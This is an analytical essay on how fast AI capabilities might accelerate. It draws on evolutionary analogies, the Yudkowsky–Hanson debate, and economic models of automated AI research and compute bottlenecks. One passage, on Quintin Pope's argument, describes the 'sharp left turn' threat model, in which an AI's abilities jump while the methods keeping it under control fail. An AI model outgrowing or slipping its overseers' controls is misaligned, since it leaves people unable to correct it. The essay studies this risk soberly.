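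Yudkowsky also anticipates the objection that culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees. On this view, the ability to accumulate knowledge may have been a one-time gain that larger brains or better algorithms could not repeat. He replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubts that such a young species has gained most of what there is to gain from sharing knowledge. People can't copy a skill from one brain to another the way AI systems could.

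However, the first small amount of sharing might bring most of the benefit, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A group that passes on even 1% of what it learns can accumulate knowledge instead of starting again each generation. Going from 1% to 99% might help much less than going from nothing to 1%. The experiments with AI agents that shared notes fit this expectation, since the agents improved on one another's work but their progress did not explode.

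### What a mind knows and how it is built

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson. One of Yudkowsky's contributions, *Surprised by Brains*, imagines a sceptic watching the first hominids. The sceptic sees no reason why brains should ever design things faster than natural selection does, because nothing like that has happened before.

Hanson thought that what a mind knows may matter more than how it is built. He defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote down everyday knowledge by hand for computers to use. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they contained so little knowledge. If that is right, one team with a clever new design can't suddenly get far ahead, because its system would still lack the knowledge. Hanson later compared minds to cities, which work well because many details fit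 together and can't be redesigned all at once.

Yudkowsky replied that a mind needs the right machinery before it can use knowledge. Chimpanzee brains have much the same structure as ours, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He suggested replacing every English word in Cyc with a random symbol to see what the system still understood. Hanson answered that the same swap would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

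Language models support part of each position. They became capable by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But nobody had to encode that knowledge by hand, because a general learning algorithm extracted it from ordinary text. The learner's design matters too, since a chimpanzee in a library would learn none of it. Content and design seem to multiply each other's effects, much as knowledge and search do.

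Hanson also pointed out that early humans could not pass improvements in their brains to chimpanzees, because separate species rarely exchange useful genes. Among humans, rivals can copy an invention, which limits the inventor's lead. He asked what would stop AI developers from copying one another. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI would leave all the others behind, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since a whole industry could advance quickly.

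According to a summary published with the debate, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says Hanson could change his mind if there were evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates. Scientists still disagree about how large those differences are.

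### A late change in what evolution favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different explanation for the speed of human progress, which he first proposed in a 2018 blog post, according to the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*. He argues that for most of our ancestors' history, natural selection favoured whatever helped individuals leave descendants in their current surroundings, and this did not particularly include the ability to make technology or accumulate culture. An ape that was slightly better at passing on knowledge might help its whole group but gain little itself. Once these abilities began to benefit individuals, selection improved them quickly.

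Christiano argues that human ability seems to have jumped suddenly because we judge it by technology, which evolution had not been selecting for. Similarly, a sprinter who takes up the long jump may improve very fast because years of training have already built most of the necessary strength, and someone who looked only at the long-jump results would see a sudden gain. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should notice and keep each small improvement, and AI should become more useful in smaller steps. Those steps could still come quickly, and Christiano expects faster change than most mainstream forecasters do.

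Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, divides this into two claims: that evolution could easily have produced culture earlier if it had been selecting for it, and that AI developers will not overlook anything comparable. Ngo gives the first a probability of about 50% and the second about 30%. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only about 15%. Ngo still moves only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff, because the estimates are rough and the argument covers only some of the relevant considerations.

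Ngo's doubts about the first claim come from three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture:

- Culture may be of little use until a species has other skills (40% likely to be the main reason).
- Evolution may have had trouble selecting for it, because a speaker needs a listener and both need some reason to trust each other (45%).
- The necessary skills may be too complex to evolve quickly (15%).

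Only the second reason clearly supports Christiano. The first could produce a jump even under steady selection, because small gains in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts an average of ten generations. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. But some skills are harder to copy than others. As copying improves, a species might keep simple skills first and harder ones later, so its total stock of knowledge could still grow smoothly.

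Ngo doubts the second claim partly because researchers have overlooked big ideas before. Many lost interest in neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. If computing power keeps growing while everyone misses an important idea, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers also understand little of what happens inside the networks they train, which makes such oversights more likely.

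*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* adds that evolution moves in small steps. If small steps led to a rapid rise in ability, there may be "cliffs" where a slight change in design makes a mind much more capable. A developer looking for the steepest improvement might be especially likely to find one. However, if selection for intelligence began late, evolution could have made fast, steady progress without a cliff. The post also objects that developers optimise for intelligence only indirectly, through substitutes such as test scores, and that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. That objection has some force, but developers also constantly check whether their models are useful, and evolution had no equivalent.

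In a later debate, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that a small change to an algorithm can produce "a lump of capability". In his 2013 paper, he had already considered whether stronger selection could explain the human brain. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N. If it does, the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. Complex new organs need many such changes, some of which can only come after others, so even strong selection would take a very long time to build a new kind of brain. Consistent with this, human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

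This makes it more plausible that modest changes had large effects. But Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, and that this could explain why brain growth seems to have accelerated. In that case, the human record shows at most that improvements didn't become drastically harder to find, not that they became easier. That is less than a sudden takeoff would require.

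### Learning that used to die with the learner

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and broaden while the methods that kept it under control stop working. He points out that most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn disappears when they die. Their offspring inherit genes, which change only slightly from one generation to the next. Brains therefore did an enormous amount of learning that never accumulated.

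Culture let people pass on part of that learning. Suppose a brain makes two small updates per second. It then makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution gets one round of selection. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one round of selection, though Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. People only had to start passing on what they were already learning to get this speedup, so it didn't require a sudden improvement in brains.

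AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Training a new model from scratch wastes the work that went into older ones, but the waste is small because each generation uses so much more computing power. If every new model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering that work would help a little. Pope concludes that AI has no hidden reserve, a billion times larger than what developers already use, that could suddenly become available.

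Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by two other routes. AI systems could do AI research, and progress could speed up sharply once they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new skills, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human change, and easier to study in advance, because researchers can already experiment with early versions of them.

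### Was the learning really lost?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this history of evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers influence their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have many neurons that respond both when they perform an action and when they see another animal do it, which may help them imitate. In the bumblebee and chimpanzee experiments, animals learned from others what they had failed to invent themselves. If saving what the last generation learned was so valuable, and animals already had ways to do it, it is odd that nearly all of the benefit went unused.

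Kulveit suggests that our ancestors may have lacked a particular discovery rather than a way to pass discoveries on. In his toy example, repeating the right string of 128 bits works as a magic spell that raises an ape's fitness by 50%. Apes could already have taught the string to their children, but one of them first had to stumble on it. Symbolic language might be a real discovery of this kind, and it would have led to many others. An AI system might come upon a similarly productive idea. Since nobody knows which explanation is right, Kulveit thinks Pope can't rule out a jump by claiming to know what caused the human one.

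One reply is that teaching by example and building dams can't pass on much general knowledge without language. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain how language began. If language began suddenly, that would fit Kulveit's account better than Pope's.

Kulveit also thinks AI does waste learning. If a person explained something new to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the explanation was lost by the next conversation. Agents can now keep notes, and developers can train a new model on records of an old one's work, but much of what a model works out during use is still lost. This is the closest thing in AI to the learning that is lost when a person dies. The potential gain from saving it may be smaller than Pope describes. If a company used as much computing power to run its models as to train them, saving all the work done during use would only double the computing power that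 contributes to the next model. The gain could be larger if a model's discoveries during use are more valuable for training than ordinary text.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that AI may repeat the human mechanism of cultural transmission. He thinks the two routes that Pope allows look much like this. AI systems that do AI research would resemble people working out how to educate others, and AI systems that gather their own training data would resemble people preparing lessons for their children. He also sees no reason why the gain must be a billionfold to count. Farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones have lasted for centuries, so a takeoff within a few years would be a similar drop in timescale.

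Mowshowitz adds that if human civilisation had grown gradually over millions of years, we would have less reason to expect a jump in AI, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence for one. Pope answers that the way evolution works made a human jump almost certain, whether or not learning systems in general tend to jump.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that learning systems have a general tendency to jump, and that this tendency would have made the human jump certain. If the jump was just as certain without the tendency, as Pope thinks, then observing it leaves our estimate at 50%. If it had only a 50% chance without the tendency, our estimate should rise to 67%. Kulveit's objection makes Pope's near-certainty hard to defend. But the more we doubt our explanation of the human jump, the less confident we can be that AI will repeat it, so the precedent should probably change our estimate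 only a little.

### Has AI already made the cultural jump?

A 2022 argument based on the cultural intelligence hypothesis supports a conclusion similar to Pope's. The hypothesis is that humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because they are better at learning from others. Early humans lacked both strong cultural skills and a large stock of knowledge to learn from, and neither could grow much without the other.

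Language models skipped this stage. Their developers gave them a huge stock of human writing from the start, so training always rewarded them for using it. They improved as they got larger, but they never suddenly gained access to that writing partway through. On this view, AI has already gone through the jump that made humans powerful, and further progress will come more slowly, from using inherited knowledge better.

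The argument depends on a hypothesis that scientists still dispute. If greater mental capacity explains much of the human advantage, more capacity could give AI a further advantage over people. Benefiting from a library also requires the ability to use it. A 12-year-old given a thousand years to read the whole internet might get little from it, while a 19-year-old might learn to choose good sources and build on them. An AI could reach a similar point, and the text it has already read would then become much more useful.

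The 2022 argument also included a prediction that the stock of knowledge would stay fairly constant until AI contributed significantly to its growth. AI's new theorems suggest that this period is ending, at least in mathematics. The argument can explain why absorbing human knowledge need not cause a second jump, but it gives little basis for predicting how fast AI will add to that knowledge.

### Discovery without a teacher

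Steven Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from culture. Humans built language, science and industry without a teacher who already had them. Each person inherited a great deal, but someone had to discover all of it first. An AI with the same ability to make discoveries could therefore advance quickly without human text, and inherited knowledge would only give it a head start.

Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, also kept improving by playing against itself and surpassed people within days. In 2023 Byrnes thought language models could not yet improve themselves in this open-ended way, but he expected a fast takeoff if someone made such learning work reliably in a general system.

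The human precedent supports the claim that discovery without a teacher is possible. It is poor evidence that such discovery would be quick, since our species took nearly 300,000 years to develop industry. An AI could think much faster than humans, but it might still have to wait for experiments. Suppose a researcher takes a week to plan an AI training run that lasts three weeks, and half of such runs succeed. That gives one success every 56 days. Now suppose an AI plans the run in an hour, more than a hundred times faster, and succeeds 75% of the time. It still needs about 28 days per success, so it makes progress only twice as fast as the researcher.

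In his exchange with Mowshowitz, Pope raises the further problem that such learning needs a verifier, and nobody has a quick, reliable one for choosing between two scientific theories or military strategies. People built science despite this difficulty, so it can't be an absolute barrier, but it suggests that AI would advance much faster in some subjects than in others. Byrnes also needs to explain why this kind of learning would arrive suddenly instead of improving gradually.

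In 2026, Byrnes still doubts that language models have this ability, because training on their own unchecked conclusions would lock in their errors. He expects the rapid advance to come from a different kind of AI. This year's results count against part of this view. Agents based on language models have proved theorems that no person had proved, and one kept improving its own code for more than a week. They did this by storing what they learned in notes, code and proofs, which is also how human mathematicians preserve most of their knowledge. Byrnes could reply that learning also permanently changes mathematicians' minds, and that nobody can understand chemistry by reading notes for ten minutes. That reply is plausible, but it no longer shows that language models can't discover much.

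All these arguments interpret the same event, and each needs culture to have played a particular role in it.

| Argument | What it assumes about culture | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: small brain changes brought vast power | It followed from better brains | Most of the power came long after the brains |
| Hanson: content matters more than design | Its content is the scarce ingredient | Chimpanzees can't use that content |
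| Christiano: selection changed late | It could have evolved earlier | It may be useless below a threshold |
| Ngo: steady selection could still produce a jump | Its value rises sharply with accurate copying | Different skills may cross the threshold at different times |
| Pope: AI has no comparable waste to recover | It saved learning that death had erased | Animals already had ways to pass on learning |
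| Kulveit: we can't rule out a similar jump | It may have begun with a lucky discovery | Nobody has identified the discovery |
| Mowshowitz: AI may repeat the mechanism | It let learners train better learners | Slow experiments may limit the process in AI |
| 2022 argument: AI has already made the jump | It explains most of the human advantage | It doesn't cover knowledge that AI adds |
| Byrnes: AI could advance without human text | People created it without a teacher | They took a very long time |

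Better evidence about how culture began would matter most for Christiano, Pope and Kulveit, who disagree about what held culture back. It would matter less for Byrnes, whose argument requires only that people built culture without outside help.

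## How would reliance on inherited knowledge change the speed of AI progress?

A simple model can show what the speed of AI progress depends on, though we can't predict that speed from human history. In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that the technology people use catches up with the best available technology at a speed proportional to the gap between the two. An AI system that learns mostly from people might behave the same way, improving fast while it has a lot left to learn from them and slowing down as it catches up.

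### A catch-up model

Let A be the amount AI knows and H the amount people know. AI closes the gap at a rate a, and it also makes discoveries in proportion to what it already knows, at a rate d:

growth of A per year = a(H − A) + dA.

The first term becomes zero once A reaches H, because nothing is left to absorb. The table uses invented numbers, with H fixed at 100, A starting at 20 and a set to 0.5.

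| Discovery rate d | Growth per year at the start | Growth per year on reaching 100 | Years to reach 100 | Further years to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41 | 5 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 20 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

With d = 0.05, AI starts by absorbing 40 units a year and discovering one. By the time it reaches the human frontier at A = 100, it gains only 5 units a year, about an eighth of its starting rate. With d = 0.5, discovery grows exactly as fast as absorption shrinks, so growth stays at 50 units a year until AI reaches the frontier, and then it compounds.

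Heavy reliance on inherited knowledge therefore causes a slowdown only if AI is also poor at discovery. Language models improved rapidly while they were well below the human frontier, but this is weak evidence of how good they are at discovery or how fast they will improve beyond that frontier. Discovery rates that differ tenfold give starting growth of 41 and 50, and a slightly different value of a could offset the difference. The 2026 proofs are much better evidence, because a model can't absorb a proof that nobody has written.

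The model is crude because it measures all knowledge on one scale and, more importantly, keeps d constant. d should fall over time if each discovery makes the next one harder, and rise if AI gets better at research. Most economic models of takeoff are about which of these effects is stronger.

### When AI does the research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expressed the condition as a single number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. A constant d in the catch-up model corresponds to an r of exactly 1.

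The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 1.2 years |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of r. Eth and Davidson's estimates range from 1 to 4. Others have central values from about 0.8 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models.

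Tadepalli objects that a single number, r, treats a large crowd of weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. The paper therefore splits r into efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. Both have to improve fast enough. Tasks that still need people hold everything up if only efficiency improves, while capability gains without efficiency gains spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

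The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. With both measured in natural logarithms per year, that is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The capability return has more parts:

k × s × (growth in task length) / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Task length here is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes half the time. The parameter s is the share of the time horizon's growth that comes from better software, and the rest comes from more computing. The parameter k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The parameter σ (sigma) measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for too little on another. With σ at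 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, halving the share of tasks that need people would raise the limit on total research output about sixfold.

| Input | Central value | Range | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 | Sources disagree by a factor of more than ten |
| Growth in research effort | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 | Based on total staff, including non-researchers |
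| Growth in task length | 6.9 times a year | 4.8 to 10.6 | Based on software and research tests |
| Software's share, s | 46% | 31% to 71% | Software and computing grew together |
| Fall-off of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Estimated from 96 test tasks |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Borrowed from models of the wider economy |

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random from these ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80% of the draws.

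Whether r is just above or just below 1 also matters less than one might infer from the 49%. On the assumptions in the table of doublings, a 1,000-fold gain takes 4.1 years at 1.07 and 5.2 years at 0.99, and both would be very fast. The width of the range matters more. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and the same gain would take about 1,800 years at the low end and about 17 months at the high end.

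Most of this uncertainty comes from the growth in efficiency. For one of the estimates Tadepalli uses, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, didn't depend on making the models larger. If only that part continued once the number of chips stopped growing, the efficiency return would be about 0.1.

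*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such a low figure. Developers may have looked for methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power. If the supply were fixed, they might look for different methods.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI already contributes enough to its own progress to sustain an acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating this way, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1/0.065).

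Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if we accept that figure and assume the earlier model gave no benefit, productivity rose by only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the benefit per point to rise. Their estimate covers the period up to mid-2026 and is weak evidence about a system that can run whole research projects.

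Past efficiency gains may also include some catching up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. For example, filtering bad text out of the training data helps a model absorb more of what people know. In the catch-up model, filtering raises a, not d, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably a one-time gain. If much of the measured progress came from such gains, r will be lower in the future than these estimates suggest. Gains from practice problems that AI systems write and check themselves have no such obvious limit.

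### Chips and experiments

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments, which could matter a great deal. Suppose a laboratory gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments. In a standard model that gives thinking and experiments equal weight, research output rises about 270-fold if thinking can easily replace experiments (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If thinking can't easily replace them (an elasticity of 0.5), output less than doubles, no matter how many researchers are added.

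Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If a firm responded by using far more computing per employee, it could probably substitute one for the other easily.

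Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. Their second model counted experiments close in size to the firm's largest training runs, which get more expensive as models grow, even while computing gets cheaper. This model gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking is useless without more experiments. Software alone could then produce an explosion only if each idea made the next one easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI.

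The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

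AI might also ease this limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers can predict the results of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, they can test 1,000 ideas with the compute needed for one large run. But each such improvement would give only a one-time boost, so predictions from small experiments would have to keep getting better to keep up with a growing population of AI researchers.

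Some work also has to be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make a change, test it and use the result to choose the next change. If 10 days of a 100-day project have to run in sequence, unlimited staff can finish it at most ten times as fast.

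Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, can raise that ceiling, and Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later or progress settles at a faster but steady rate. Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

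### Harder ideas and slower tests

Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in other industries, including agriculture. An AI system that put constant effort into discovery would presumably slow down too.

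But progress can accelerate even as research productivity falls. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. Denser chips still needed people to design their successors, so chip research didn't explode. If AI could do that work, the same returns would favour acceleration, at least until chips approached physical limits.

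In most of science, checking an idea takes longer than checking a proof or a program. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes how AI speeds up literature searches, coding and analysis even where physical experiments remain the slowest step. It adds that AI can compare a hypothesis with far more past results than a person can, which should lead to better experiments.

Many scientists already seem to be producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports on 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists'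 own estimates, and Google, which sells AI tools, helped to run the study. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI increases its supply from ten to 30, it can test the best ten. If that raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

Choosing which ideas to test is harder when nobody can judge them beforehand. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. More robots and laboratories would help, but they cannot shorten a five-year trial to one year. Missing tacit knowledge, as with Fogbank, could also slow an AI system's experiments.

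### What could keep discovery fast

AI has some advantages that past researchers lacked. Trammell expects that replacing human teams with AI could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, because new copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and records of experiments. AI can also search many possibilities in parallel, which helps mostly in subjects where a verifier can discard the failures with little effort.

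People also learn from AI, so H doesn't have to stay at 100. For example, Pass generalised a step from OpenAI's October 2026 proof about matrix multiplication, and later models can read that work. Suppose people use AI's results so well that H grows by 10% a year, while AI's own discovery rate stays at 0.05. In the catch-up model, A then settles about 9% below H and also grows by 10% a year, twice as fast as it would through discovery alone, because there is always more human knowledge for AI to absorb.

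AI can also contribute to hardware. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software feedback loop from two hardware loops, one through chip technology and one through chip production. The hardware loops are slower because they require building factories and power plants, but they would supply the extra computing that Whitfill and Wu's second model requires.

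Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine such loops in a simple simulation based on recent trends. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Real growth would meet physical limits, so the useful finding is that modest automation outside software can add a lot to the feedback. The simulation starts from full automation of software research and does not estimate when that will happen.

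### Why mathematics and software may move first

Using a single A and a single d hides large differences between subjects. Suppose the discovery rate is 0.5 in one subject and 0.05 in another, and AI starts at 20 in both, with H at 100. After three years, AI reaches about 200 in the first subject and 87 in the second. After ten years, it reaches about 6,700 in the first and 130 in the second. People working in the first subject would see a sudden takeoff, while people in the second would see AI catch up with them and then improve by about 5% a year.

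Mathematics and software probably resemble the first subject, because a system can test an idea in minutes or hours with little equipment, and failures do little harm. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to come first in areas where results are easy to verify, including parts of mathematics, coding and the improvement of algorithms. Medicine and much of engineering look more like the second, because a new drug still has to go through trials and a new kind of bridge has to stand up for years.

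Progress in AI software could be uneven too. Suppose half of a model's computation comes from a component that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the first half, the whole system would only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while AI improved the first component, then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect the largest gains where testing takes few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. A spurt could look like the start of an explosion in AI progress, then stop until AI learned to improve the other component.

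The slower subjects could still speed up later. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples. That would help in medicine as well as in software, because patient data are scarce. A reliable simulation of human cells could have an even larger effect, since it would give biologists something like a proof checker. But they would first need to run a great many experiments on real cells to build one.
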